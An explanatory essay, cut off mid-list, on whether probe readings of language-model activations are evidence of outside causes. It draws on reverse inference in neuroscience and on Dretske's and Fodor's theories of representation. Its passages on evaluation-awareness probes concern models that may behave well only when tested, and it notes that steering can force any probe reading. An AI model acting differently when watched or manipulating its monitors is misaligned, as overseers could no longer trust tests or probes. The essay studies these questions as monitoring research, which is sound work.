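# Whether activation readings inside a neural network are evidence of outside causes

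## How a reading is taken inside a network and what can cause it

An artificial neural network turns an input into an output through layers of arithmetic. Training on examples sets the constants in that arithmetic, called weights. Each layer produces lists of numbers called activations, and for about a decade researchers have trained small classifiers, called probes, to compute a score from those lists. People usually take the score as a fact about something outside the network, such as that a comment is toxic, a request seeks help with a cyberattack, or a text is a test. Google already runs probes for cyberattack requests on user-facing versions of its Gemini models. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) write in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that the main attraction of probes is how little computation they add, since the model computes the activations anyway.

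How strong such a score is as evidence depends on what else could have produced it. An experimenter can get a "test" score on any text by writing numbers directly into a network. The network can also produce that score without intervention, on a text that didn't come from a test.

### From a situation to a score

In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) examined whether prompts from tests and prompts from ordinary use produce different activations inside Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an 80-layer language model from Meta. Safety testers care about this because a test is useless if the model behaves well only when tested.

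The causes of a reading start outside the computer, when a researcher runs a benchmark (a fixed set of questions for scoring models) or someone wants a passage about trams for a guidebook to Morocco. Software splits the resulting text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network receives only the tokens, so who typed the text and why can affect the reading only through the wording.

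The network first swaps each token for a vector, which in a model of this size is a list of 8,192 numbers. Every layer then reads the vector at each token's position and adds something to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer as follows, leaving out some rescaling steps:

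h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the residual stream after layer ℓ. Attn is attention, which carries information between token positions, and MLP is a multi-layer perceptron, which works on each position separately. The MLP's input, h′_ℓ, is the residual stream with attention's output added. In language models of this type, attention carries information only from earlier tokens to later ones. The activation at the third token can therefore hold information about only the first three tokens, while the activation at the last token can hold information about the whole prompt.

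A linear probe reads one of these vectors. *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025), which uses a probe to catch statements that a source document does not support, has the standard formula:

s = w · h + b

The probe's score is s = w · h + b, where h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The dot product w · h multiplies each number in h by the matching number in w and adds up the results. For example, with three numbers instead of 8,192, if h = (2, 1, 3), w = (1, −1, 0) and b = −0.5, then s = 2 − 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5. A score above a threshold counts as a yes. The threshold is often zero, which would make this reading a yes. Because the third weight is zero, the reading would be 0.5 whatever the third number in h was.

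w is a direction in the space of possible activations, and the score measures how far h lies along it. Nguyen and colleagues take the dot product at every token, average it over the prompt, and compare the average with a threshold that serves the same purpose as b.

### Training a probe and measuring its accuracy

The weights w come from labelled examples. *Undercurrent* (2026), which presents software for running probes on live models, includes an example small enough to run on a laptop. The developers took 2,000 online comments, half of them toxic by crowd rating, ran each through the early language model GPT-2, and kept one residual-stream vector per comment, from the last token. They used 70% of the comments for training, 15% to choose which version of the probe to keep, and 15% for the final test. They trained the probe with logistic regression, which converts the score into a number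 between 0 and 1 using σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). This number is the estimated probability that the comment is toxic. Training adjusts w and b to bring the probabilities near 1 for toxic comments and near 0 for the others, as far as a single direction allows.

Nguyen and colleagues used a simpler method. Their best probe came from 203 entries such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM eval process?", each with a yes or a no filled in as the model's answer. They took the difference between the average activation at the "yes" answers and the average at the "no" answers. None of the entries was a real user's prompt or an ordinary benchmark question, so only a check on other data can connect the resulting direction with actual tests.

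Any probe needs a check against overfitting, because a classifier with thousands of inputs can fit noise. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes a probe with 8,192 inputs and 100 training examples, which would fit its training data perfectly whether or not the activations carried any signal. The probe was therefore scored only on examples held out of training. The whole procedure was then repeated 200 times per layer with shuffled labels, to measure how well it scores by chance.

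Once the threshold is set, two rates describe the probe's performance. The hit rate is the share of positive cases (real tests, say) that the probe flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of negative cases it flags. A more lenient threshold raises both, so whoever sets it has to decide how many false alarms to accept for more hits. Nguyen and colleagues chose the threshold with the largest gap between the two rates. Kramár and colleagues gave most weight to false alarms on harmless traffic, in a domain where legitimate security work looks a lot like an attack.

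Papers often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. The curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly drawn positive case scores higher than a randomly drawn negative one, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect ranking. The toxicity probes in *Undercurrent* reached 0.82 to 0.85, depending on the layer. The test probe of Nguyen and colleagues reached 0.816, so it ranks about 18 in every 100 pairs in the wrong order. A random direction at the same layer scored 0.517, and classifiers that used only the prompt's length or its number of special characters scored 0.584 and 0.598. The 0.816 is probably slightly too high, since the team picked the best layer by its score on the same dataset.

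A deployed probe can also become less reliable while its AUROC hardly changes. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) examined what happens when developers update a model but keep its old probe and threshold. The false-alarm rate could shift even though the probe still ranked cases well, because the scores had moved relative to the threshold. Judging how much evidence a single "yes" provides therefore requires the two rates at the threshold in use.

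Even excellent rates show only that the property can be recovered from the activations. Barez and colleagues stress that whether the network uses the property is a separate question.

### Features and steering

Probes need labels, so researchers have to decide beforehand what to look for. A learned feature is a direction in activation space that an algorithm finds without labels. The algorithm typically searches for a large set of directions that lets it rebuild each activation from only a few of them. Researchers then name each feature after the inputs on which it is most active, and this name is a hypothesis.

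Researchers can also write to the residual stream. In steering, they add a vector v to the activation while the network runs:

h ← h + αv

The number α sets the strength. Common choices for v are a probe's weight vector and the difference between average activations on two kinds of prompt. If a probe reads the activations at the same point in the network, its new score is w · (h + αv) + b, which is the old score plus α(w · v). If v = w for the toy probe, then w · v = 2, and setting α = −0.5 moves the reading from 0.5 to −0.5. This changes the probe's answer from yes to no, even though the prompt is the same. Anyone who can edit the activations can therefore give a linear probe any reading they like.

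### What the reading is about

"This is a test" can be a claim about the text (it has the features of a test item), the situation behind the text (somebody is running a test), or the network (it is in whatever state it enters when it processes tests). On most prompts these claims are all true or all false, so they are easy to confuse.

A user might, in the middle of ordinary work, send a question that looks like a multiple-choice exam item. The probe's "yes" is right if it is about the text, but wrong if it is about the situation, since nobody is running a test. If it is about the network, neither the wording nor the user's purpose settles whether it is right, and one would have to look at what the network does next. Probes can misclassify such prompts on a large scale. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026), a conventionally trained probe classified 94.5%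 of users' chat prompts as evaluation after they had been rewritten in exam format. Nguyen and colleagues found the same kind of error in prompts that had not been rewritten. The prompts labelled "deployment" that their probe classified as tests included a request to find the three least common values in a list of nine numbers.

The network processes every prompt in these datasets during an experiment, including those labeled "deployment". That label records where the text originally came from, not the circumstances in which the network is processing it now. A probe trained on such labels can learn the marks that different origins leave on a text, but it has no examples from which to learn anything else about the situation.

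Testing whether a probe tracks the network's own state requires a measure of that state that is separate from the prompt's origin. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) measures whether a probe can tell evaluation prompts from deployment prompts and, separately, whether the model says that it is under evaluation. The probe could tell the prompts apart in every model, with an AUROC above 0.7 in the best layer. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studies a language model that emits a marker, and uses that marker instead of the prompt's origin to label the data for its probes. The best of ten probes had a median AUROC of 0.661 across four benchmarks. Directions from contrasting examples, which are closely related to the one Nguyen and colleagues used, had medians between 0.45 and 0.56, roughly chance. This result comes from one specially built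 model and may not carry over to others, but it is a reason not to assume that a probe that sorts prompts by origin also tracks the network's state.

### Causes inside the network

A reading has an external cause when the property is present in the text or in the situation that produced it. It has an internal cause when something in the network produces the reading even though the property is absent. This can happen in two different ways.

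One cause is a perturbation, in which an experimenter steers the network and the score moves by α(w · v) whatever the prompt contains. The other is the network's own processing. A passage about saddles and hay might raise a "horse" reading even if no horse appears in it, because those things often appear together in the training data. Whether the cause counts as external or internal here depends on the target. In the exam-format case, the same activation has an external cause if the target is the format, which is present, and an internal cause if the target is an actual test, which is not.

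An internal cause of this second sort still depends on the network's input. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes neural networks as deterministic functions of their inputs. Without an intervention, the weights and the tokens received so far determine every activation. The model may draw its next token at random from the probabilities it has computed, but that token then becomes part of the input for the next step. The saddles and the hay therefore contributed to the "horse" reading, and calling its cause internal means that the horse was missing.

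On real hardware, the same prompt can give slightly different readings, because computers round numbers and the order in which they add them can alter the last digits. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces most of the variation on shared servers to batch size, the number of requests that a server processes together, which changes the order of addition. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured the effect on probes in three mid-sized models. Changing the batch size or number format for the same prompt changed 0.076% of verdicts. During generation, rounding sometimes led the model to produce a different word. Where that had happened, 12.9% of verdicts changed, compared with 0.12% to 0.15% where the words still matched. So almost all of the instability came from differences in the generated text.

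Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that in language models of the standard design, different prompts almost surely give different activations at the last token. They also wrote an algorithm that reconstructs a prompt from the activations at every position of a layer. It recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from a small GPT-2 without an error. A natural activation, one that the network reaches by processing an input, therefore identifies the text that produced it. It cannot contain more information about the situation than that text does, because the text was the network's only input.

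A reading reduces the thousands of numbers in an activation to one, so many different activations give the same reading. The toy probe returns 0.5 for (2, 1, 3), (2, 1, −40) and (5, 4, 0). An experimenter can also bring the reading of any other activation to 0.5 by adding the right vector.

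## Whether a possible internal cause removes the evidence

Anyone who can edit activations can produce a positive reading on any prompt. One might conclude that a positive reading is worthless as evidence about anything outside the network. The argument has four steps:

1. A reading depends only on the activation.
2. The same activation can have an external cause or an internal one.
3. So the reading cannot settle which kind of cause produced it.
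4. So the reading is no evidence of the external cause.

Both premises are true. A linear probe's formula contains only the activation and some constants. Identical activations can also have different causes. A researcher can record the activation that a network reaches on a passage about a horse, then write it over the activation at the same point for a passage about income tax. The two activations are then identical, although the second passage doesn't mention a horse. If the probe is meant to detect the situation behind the text, no intervention is needed. A user who pastes a benchmark question into an ordinary chat can give the network the same tokens as a tester running the benchmark, and the activations will then be the same apart from rounding.

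If an internal cause and an outside cause produce identical activations, no calculation on the activation can distinguish them. The reading can still be evidence of an outside cause, because evidence only has to make something more probable than it was before. A doorbell sounds the same whether a visitor or a short circuit rings it, but the ring is still good evidence of a visitor because visitors ring doorbells far more often than short circuits do.

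### Müller's doctrine of specific nerve energies

An earlier version of this argument arose in physiology. In 1840, the German physiologist Johannes Müller set out the "doctrine of specific nerve energies" as a series of ten laws. *Realism without Tears I* (Isaac, 2019) reconstructs the reasoning behind them.

Müller started from experiments in which pressure on the eye made a person see colours, and an electric current made the person see a flash if it reached the eye or hear ringing if it reached the ear. Causes inside the body have the same effects. Blood congesting the small vessels of the retina produces flashes of light, and one patient went on having visions after losing an eye. Müller inferred that people are directly aware only of the condition of their nerves, so someone who sees a flash is aware of an active optic nerve, whether light, a finger or a battery excited it. Likewise,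 a "horse" reading is in the first place a fact about an activation.

Müller still held, in his eighth law, that the nerves "indicate" properties of the external world through the changes that external causes produce in them. Interpreters disagree about his grounds for this claim. On the traditional interpretation, which Isaac finds in the historian Edwin Boring, the claim rests on frequency, because light stimulates the eye much more often than pressure or electricity does. Isaac objects that Müller never argues for this. Instead, Müller shows that several senses can detect the same property, such as spatial extension or vibration. Isaac therefore reads Müller as a structural realist, someone who holds that we can know how things are related to one another but not what they are in themselves. On this reading, patterns that recur across the senses, such as shape, provide this knowledge.

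Isaac's interpretation seems to fit Müller's text better, but the traditional one gives a more direct answer to the question about probes, which is whether a particular thing is present now. Agreement between channels can also help answer that question, provided the channels go wrong for different reasons. One of Müller's own examples violates this condition, since a narcotic in the blood can produce sparks before the eyes and ringing in the ears at the same time. Two probes that read the same residual stream could similarly go wrong together.

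The psychologist J. W. Bridges objected in 1912 that unusual causes never really deceive anyone, because the sensations they produce feel different. A battery, for example, tastes unlike any food. Isaac replies that people do sometimes mistake a ringing in their ears for a hum outside, or a chemical burn for a burn from heat. Whoever is right about sensations, the objection does not apply to a probe's score, because a score of 0.5 is the same number whether the activation was steered or natural. The intervention may have left other traces in the activation, but the score does not include them.

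### The likelihood ratio

Probability theory gives an exact form to the difference between failing to settle a question and being no evidence about it. The strength of a positive reading as evidence is its likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(positive reading | property present) / P(positive reading | property absent)

This is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate. In 1965 the philosopher Ian Hacking turned the idea into a general rule: data support one hypothesis over another if they are more probable under the first, so that the ratio is above 1. Bayes' rule then says how far to change one's mind:

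odds after the reading = odds before the reading × likelihood ratio

A positive reading settles the matter only if the false-alarm rate is zero. It is no evidence at all only if the false-alarm rate equals the hit rate. The possibility of internal causes shows that the false-alarm rate is above zero, and the sceptical argument goes wrong by treating this as if it made the two rates equal. (On the philosopher Fred Dretske's strict notion of information, which requires certainty, any false-alarm rate above zero is already enough to deny that a reading carries information.)

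Suppose a property is present in 10% of inputs, and a probe for it has a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. Out of 20,000 inputs, 2,000 have the property, and the probe flags 1,900 of them. It also flags 180 of the other 18,000. A positive reading is therefore right in 1,900 cases out of 2,080, or 91%.

Now suppose that in 5% of the inputs without the property, something happens inside the network that triggers the probe 90% of the time. Those 900 inputs produce 810 false alarms, and the other 17,100 produce 171 more at the old rate of 1%. Of the 2,881 positive readings, 1,900 are now correct, so a positive reading still raises the probability of the property from 10% to 66%. It is much weaker evidence than before, though, because the likelihood ratio has dropped from 95 to about 17.

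The result depends heavily on how common the internal event is:

| Share of property-absent inputs with the internal event | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio | Positive readings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 95 | 91% |
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 87 | 91% |
| 1% | 1.9% | 50 | 85% |
| 5% | 5.5% | 17 | 66% |
| 20% | 18.8% | 5 | 36% |
| 100% | 90% | 1.06 | 10.5% |

An event that occurs once in a thousand inputs barely weakens the evidence. The evidence nearly disappears only when the event occurs almost every time the property is absent. If an experimenter overwrote every activation with the same numbers, the reading would be the same with and without the property, so it would provide no evidence.

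The relevant frequency is the one where people use the probe. A false-alarm rate from a test set already includes the internal causes that occurred in that set, and the extra 5% in the example stands for causes that the test set missed. Devbunova's probe, for example, classified nearly all chat prompts in exam format as evaluations. This barely affects the probe's readings on ordinary traffic if hardly any users write in that format, but if most users are teachers preparing exams, a positive reading is almost no evidence of an evaluation.

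The share of inputs that have the property also affects the conclusion, but not the strength of the evidence. If only one input in 1,000 has the property, a positive reading from the original probe, before any internal event is added, is right about 9% of the time. With the internal event, it is right 1.7% of the time. These percentages are low because the property is rare, and the likelihood ratios are still 95 and 17.

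Hacking's rule can favour an internal cause if a sceptic chooses the hypothesis to fit the reading. Suppose the hypothesis is that some event inside the network was certain to produce exactly this reading. The reading then has a probability of 100%, compared with 95% if the property is present, so the rule favours the internal event. *BREAKING THE LAW! (of likelihood)*, a 2014 post on the blog Error Statistics, attacks the rule for a similar reason, because anyone who hunts for an impressive fit can easily find a rival hypothesis that does better. Comparing "present" with "absent" as a whole avoids the problem here, since each internal event then counts only in proportion to how often it happens. An event that is certain to trigger the probe but happens in one input in a million adds about one in a million to the false-alarm rate.

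### Reverse inference from brain activity

Neuroscientists have argued for two decades about a similar inference. For example, researchers see that a brain region is active during a task. Earlier studies found the same region active when people experienced a reward, so the researchers conclude that the task is rewarding. Poldrack, in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), called this "reverse inference" and complained of an epidemic of it. In one of Poldrack's examples, researchers scanned rats and concluded from activity in a region called the striatum that suckling pups is more rewarding than cocaine.

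This inference fails as a deduction because other processes can activate the same region. Poldrack thought it could still provide some information, and used a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons to estimate how much. He tested this on Broca's area, which textbooks associate with language. The region was active in 166 of the 869 comparisons that involved language (19%) and in 199 of the 2,353 that did not (8.5%). These percentages correspond to a probe's hit rate and false-alarm rate, and their ratio is 2.3. If the probability of language processing was 50% beforehand, activity in the region raises it to 69%.

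Poldrack cites a convention that treats a ratio between 1 and 3 as weak evidence and a ratio above 10 as strong. By that convention, the probe in the worked example would count as strong evidence even if the internal event occurred in 5% of inputs without the property. For Broca's area, even odds are too high a starting point, because only 27% of the comparisons in the database involved language. Starting from 27%, the probability of language given activity in the region is 45%. The ratio also varied with the size of the region, from 4.5 for a cube 4 millimetres wide to 1.7 for one 40 millimetres wide.

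Some researchers took this to mean that reverse inference is never valid. *When fixing problems kills personal development* (2023), a brain-imaging study, calls that conclusion "overly pessimistic and unwarranted". Poldrack also denied ever calling the inference wholly fallacious, in a 2013 blog post titled *Is reverse inference a fallacy?* Researchers still use the critique in its more careful form. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (2025) applies it to scans of people making moral judgments, where the active regions serve many processes, so their activity is poor evidence for any one of them.

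Poldrack's post responded to Florian Hutzler, who had argued that reverse inference can work well if researchers calculate the probabilities within a single task. Poldrack agreed with the analysis but doubted that it covered much of what researchers do, because they rarely apply reverse inference within a single task and nearly always use it where they don't know what to expect. This is also a serious worry for probes, because a probe's error rates come from a test set, and developers may most want to use it on inputs unlike any in that set.

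A dispute about pain shows how a reading can be evidence for something that is still improbable. In 2015 Matthew Lieberman and Naomi Eisenberger concluded from NeuroSynth, a database of more than 11,000 brain-imaging studies, that a region called the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex is selective for pain. In *Pain in the ACC?* (2016), Wager, Atlas and colleagues classified by hand the topics of 240 studies that reported activity around one of the supposedly selective locations. Only 12% were about pain, while half of the studies of the wider region were about cognition.

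Calzavarini and Cevolani report in *Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience* (2022) that pain appears in about 3.5% of the studies in the database. Activity at this location therefore seems to make pain about three times as probable, though the comparison is rough because the two percentages come from different ways of counting. A researcher who concluded from this activity that a study was about pain would still usually be wrong. Wager and colleagues say their analysis does not imply that the region lacks pain-related information.

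Calzavarini and Cevolani distinguish "weak" reverse inference, which picks out a hypothesis worth testing, from "strong" reverse inference, which gives a reason to accept one. This distinction is also useful for probes. A reading that is right 12% of the time can justify a closer look at a conversation, but it is far too weak to justify banning the user.

### When nobody knows how often internal causes occur

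All of these calculations depend on a false-alarm rate. A defender of the sceptical argument can object that nobody knows how often internal causes occur, so the resulting percentages are unjustified.

Neuroscientists have had similar trouble choosing starting probabilities. Memory appears in 16% of the studies in the NeuroSynth database and pain in 3.5%, but these figures reflect what scientists choose to study at least as much as how often people remember things or are in pain. By default, NeuroSynth sets the starting probability of every mental process to 50%. Calzavarini and Cevolani report criticism that this default hides large differences in how common the processes are, and that the frequencies in the database may not match those in the real world.

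Not knowing a rate is different from knowing that it is high, though. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the internal event in the worked example never happens and that it happens in 20% of the inputs without the property. The false-alarm rate to use for a single reading is then the average of 1% and 18.8%, which is 9.9%, and a positive reading has a 52% chance of being right. That is well below 91% but well above the original 10%.

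A rough upper limit on how often the internal event happens can also be enough. In the same example, a positive reading is more likely right than wrong as long as the event happens in fewer than about 11% of the inputs without the property.

If any internal cause of unknown frequency cancelled the evidence, every instrument would be disqualified, so this standard gives no reason to distrust probes in particular. A worn contact can change the reading of an electronic thermometer, and dust can set off a smoke alarm. Nobody has a complete list of the faults that can occur inside a thermometer, let alone their frequencies. The eyes people would use to check the thermometer also respond to pressure and electricity.

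This reply supports only the claim that activation readings can be evidence. People trust thermometers because they have repeatedly checked them against other thermometers and against things of known temperature, such as melting ice. A probe needs comparable checks before anyone should trust it as much.

Such checks don't require a list of internal causes. Developers can collect inputs that they know lack the property and count the positive readings. If 300 independently drawn inputs produce none, the false-alarm rate is probably below 1%, because the usual 95% upper limit with no false alarms in n inputs is about 3/n. This limit applies only to inputs of the same kind as those 300, so it doesn't cover prompts that an attacker writes to trigger the probe. Such a limit is also hard to obtain for a property like "the model believes that this is a test", because developers have no sure way of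 collecting inputs on which the model lacks that belief. The objection still largely holds for properties of that kind.

### The data-processing inequality

Even a probe with no internal causes to worry about can provide only so much evidence about a situation, because the text is the network's only connection with it. Information theory makes this limit precise. The mutual information between two things X and Y is

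I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

H(X) is the uncertainty about X, in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains after learning Y. Mutual information is zero exactly when learning Y never changes the probability of X. In the worked example, the uncertainty about the property is 0.47 bits before anyone reads the probe. The reading removes 0.38 bits on average, or 0.29 bits if the internal event happens in 5% of the inputs without the property.

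Now let X be the situation, T the text and A the activation. The data-processing inequality states that

I(X; A) ≤ I(X; T)

The activation cannot carry more information about the situation than the text does. To see why, consider how much the text and the activation together reveal about the situation. One can count the text's contribution first and then whatever the activation adds, or the other way round, and the total must be the same:

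I(X; T) + I(X; A | T) = I(X; A) + I(X; T | A)

The second term on the left is zero because the text and the fixed weights determine the activation, so the activation adds no information about X once the text is known. The last term on the right cannot be negative. Therefore I(X; T) is at least as large as I(X; A). By the same reasoning, the reading cannot carry more information about X than the activation does.

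Suppose a network receives exactly the same benchmark prompt from testers three times out of four, and from users who have pasted it into a chat the rest of the time. The activations are the same in both cases, so no probe at any layer can justify more than 75% confidence that the prompt is a test.

The inequality assumes that the network computes the activation from the text alone, as it does when nobody intervenes. If a researcher steered the network towards "test" whenever a real test was under way, the activation would carry information that the text lacks.

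Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, used the inequality to challenge a common interpretation of probes. Researchers had trained probes to recover grammatical facts, such as whether "love" is a noun or a verb in a given sentence, from the activations of BERT, an early language model. When a probe did well, they often concluded that BERT had encoded knowledge of grammar. But BERT's activations can't contain more information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence itself does.

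If different sentences always produce different activations, the activations can't contain less information about grammar than the sentence either, because one could in principle work out the sentence from them. Pimentel and colleagues considered this a mild assumption, and the proof by Nikolaou and colleagues has since supported it. If the assumption holds, the activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, and we know this before training any probe.

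A probe can still be useful, because information that is present may be hard to extract. The number 8,051 determines its prime factors, 83 and 97, but someone who needs them still has to work them out. Similarly, a network's layers can turn a property that depends on a text's wording in a complicated way into one that a single dot product can detect.

Experiments by Pimentel and colleagues show that a probe can extract less information than the activations contain. They compared BERT's activations with vectors from fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence. In theory, BERT's activations must contain at least as much information about a word's part of speech, because they identify both the word and its sentence. Yet the estimated information was higher for BERT in only five of eleven languages. In Turkish, a probe on BERT's activations left 0.36 bits of uncertainty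 about the part of speech, while one on fastText's vectors left only 0.23. Pimentel and colleagues attributed this to the difficulty of learning the necessary functions from a finite training set. They recommended that future work focus on "ease of extraction", but did not define it.

They also argued that researchers should always choose the probe that performs best, however complex it is. This seems right for someone who only wants evidence about the text or the situation, since all that matters then is how well the readings separate the cases. But that person could also use a separate classifier that reads the text directly. The probe is better only if it takes less compute, as Google's developers found with Gemini, or if the network has already done processing that a small classifier could not repeat.

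If the question is about the network, the text can't replace a probe. Two models can receive the same prompt and only one of them refuse it, so the prompt without the weights doesn't determine what happened inside either. A reading can be evidence of what happened inside, though that evidence may be limited. Weiskopf, in *Data Mining the Brain to Decode the Mind* (2020), points out that brain activity can predict a mental process without carrying it out, for example because both are effects of a third thing. Weiskopf compares such activity to a biomarker in medicine, such as the haemoglobin A1C level that doctors use to detect diabetes. Likewise, a probe that predicts a model's refusals almost perfectly could be reading a by-product that plays no part in producing them.

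## When a reading counts as an error

A false alarm is an error by the standard of whoever labelled the data. Developers who build a probe to detect horses will count a positive reading on a picture of a cow as a mistake. Whether the network itself has made a mistake is a different question, because the developers' label plays no part in the network's processing.

Suppose a network processes photographs, and one direction in its activation space reliably picks out photographs of horses. We can call an activation far along this direction the horse state. A photograph of a cow in a dark field also puts the network into the horse state. An experimenter then shows the network a photograph of an empty beach and produces the horse state by injection, adding the direction to the activation. We could say that the state stands for a horse and is wrong both times, or that it stands for "horse, or cow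 at night, or injection" and is right both times.

Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing between these descriptions the disjunction problem, because a disjunction is a statement that joins alternatives with "or". They developed it for thoughts, but used much the same test cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* lists things other than dogs that might trigger a person's mental representation of a dog, including a fox in poor light and a set of microelectrodes in the brain.

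### The problem stated exactly

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the problem its best-known form. Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, examined causal theories, on which a state stands for something because that thing causes it. The simplest theory of this kind leaves no room for error:

1. Horses, cows at night and injections all cause the horse state.
2. A state stands for whatever causes it, so this one stands for "horse, cow at night or injection".
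3. An occurrence of the state is correct if what it stands for is present.
4. One of the three causes is present whenever the state occurs, so every occurrence is correct.

A solution must show why horses, and not the other two causes, determine what the state represents. It cannot rely on notions such as meaning or correctness, because the theory is supposed to explain them.

Better statistics do not help. Suppose the horse state occurs 1,000 times, 950 times because of a horse, 40 times because of a cow at night and 10 times because of an injection. Given the state, the probability is 95% that a horse caused it, 99% that a horse or a cow at night did, and 100% that one of the three did. Adding a cause to the list can never lower the probability, so if we look for the condition that is most probable given the state, we will always favour the longest list.

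One response is to require only a positive correlation, not a perfect match. Sober, Shapiro and Roche (2018), in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning*, point out that this obviously allows for error. The horse state makes a horse more probable but can still occur without one. It also makes "horse or cow at night" more probable, so correlation alone doesn't determine which of the two the state represents. To address this, Sober and colleagues identify circumstances in which natural selection favours a belief with the content "X" over one with the content "X or Y".

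Indicating a condition is different from representing it. A reading indicates an outside condition if it makes that condition more probable, and the horse state indicates many conditions at once. Representation has to be more selective, because a state that represents a horse must be wrong when there isn't one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no proposal for distinguishing the two is generally accepted. The main proposals differ more on the cow case than on the injection case.

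### Dretske on information and function

Fred Dretske started from the mathematical theory of communication. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, defines what it takes for a signal r to carry the information that something is F:

P(F | r, k) = 1, while P(F | k) < 1

Here k is whatever the receiver already knows. A probability of 95% is not enough, and Dretske gives three reasons for being so strict:

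- Nobody who draws a ball unseen from a bag of 94 red and 6 white balls knows that it is red, so it would be odd to say that they have the information that it is red.
- Information should survive copying. With a threshold of 90%, two links that each pass on a message with 91% reliability would both carry the information, but the chain as a whole might reach only about 83%.
- A signal could carry two pieces of information at 91% each and yet fail to carry the two together.

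Dretske calculates the probabilities in his definition with certain "channel conditions" held fixed. For a voltmeter, this means setting aside the possibility that the spring has weakened or that a prankster has interfered with the meter. Any instrument might fail, so if every such possibility counted, no instrument would carry any information.

An experimenter who injects directions is much like Dretske's prankster. As long as nobody is editing activations, the possibility of an injection doesn't count, and the horse state can carry the information that the photograph shows a horse. During an injection that condition fails, and the state no longer carries this information. The case of the cow at night is harder to set aside, because the instrument is working normally. One could treat daylight as a channel condition, and Dretske admits that the choice of what to hold fixed is partly pragmatic.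 If daylight is not a channel condition, the horse state carries only the information that the photograph shows either a horse or a cow at night.

The state doesn't carry false information in either case, because Dretske holds that there is no such thing. To explain how error is possible, he added a learning period. Teachers show a child birds and other animals, and correct the child's answers, until some structure in the child's brain responds to the information that a thing is a bird. If the child later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", the aeroplane has triggered a structure that developed to carry different information, and the child has a false belief. On this account, the state is an error in the injection case, assuming that nobody injected anything during training, and in the cow case, assuming that the training photographs included no cows at night.

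Fodor objected that the learning period only hides the problem. If a cow at night had turned up during training, it would have triggered the state then too. The state was therefore sensitive to "horse or cow at night" all along, and the lack of such cows in training was an accident. Dretske's own method for finding out what a child has learned supports this objection. He suggests testing the child on rust and air to show that the child has learned "water" and not "contains oxygen". The same kind of test on the network would show that it responds to cows at night.

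Fodor also doubted that there is a definite moment when learning stops and error becomes possible. This is less of a worry for many neural networks than for children, since developers usually fix the weights before release, but the first objection applies to both.

Dretske later used function to explain error. As Feser (2010) describes it, people take even a faulty doorbell's ring to mean somebody has pressed the button, because the bell's function is to signal this. But people gave the doorbell its function, and Dretske needed functions that arise without a designer.

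*Building Belief* (Stich 1990) describes how Dretske's 1988 book derives functions from learning. A rat is in a box where pressing a bar delivers food only when a light is on. The rat has an internal state that occurs when the light is on, and training connects this state to bar-pressing because it indicates the light. Indicating the light then becomes the state's function, and the state misrepresents if it occurs when the light is off. Similarly, training might connect a network's horse state to the output "horse" because the state indicates horses. If the horse state is then injected while the network processes a picture of a beach, the state is clearly in error.

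One of Stich's examples shows why the cow remains difficult. Birds learn to avoid monarch butterflies, which taste foul, and the harmless viceroy looks much the same. On Dretske's notion of indication, a state indicates something only if the state would not occur without it. The bird's internal state therefore indicates monarchs where there are no viceroys, but only "monarch or viceroy" where viceroys are common. If viceroys gradually become rarer from one end of a region to the other, there is no clear point where the state starts to indicate monarchs alone. Likewise, whether the cow at night is an error would depend on how common such cows were in the training photographs, and at intermediate frequencies there would be no answer.

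A defender could accept this vagueness, since many useful distinctions have unclear boundaries. Stich's other objection is more serious. The rat's state indicates that the light is on, but also that the experimenter has closed a switch and that pressing the bar will produce food. Stich found nothing in the notion of function that determines whether the state's function is to indicate the light or the food.

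Dretske's example of a natural function has the same difficulty. Certain marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that, in the northern hemisphere, guide them down and away from oxygen, which is toxic to them. An experimenter with a bar magnet can guide them up instead. Their magnets have either misrepresented where the oxygen-free water is or correctly represented the direction of the local magnetic field. Godfrey-Smith (1992) concluded in *Indication and adaptation* that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function fails, though in ways that point towards a better theory.

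### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution, first published in 1987, compares the causes with one another. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, illustrate it with the concept of a zebra. A cleverly painted mule can trigger the concept, but only because zebras do. Applied to the horse state, the theory has three conditions:

1. It is a law that horses cause the state.
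2. If horses did not cause the state, cows at night would not cause it either.
3. If cows at night did not cause the state, horses still would.

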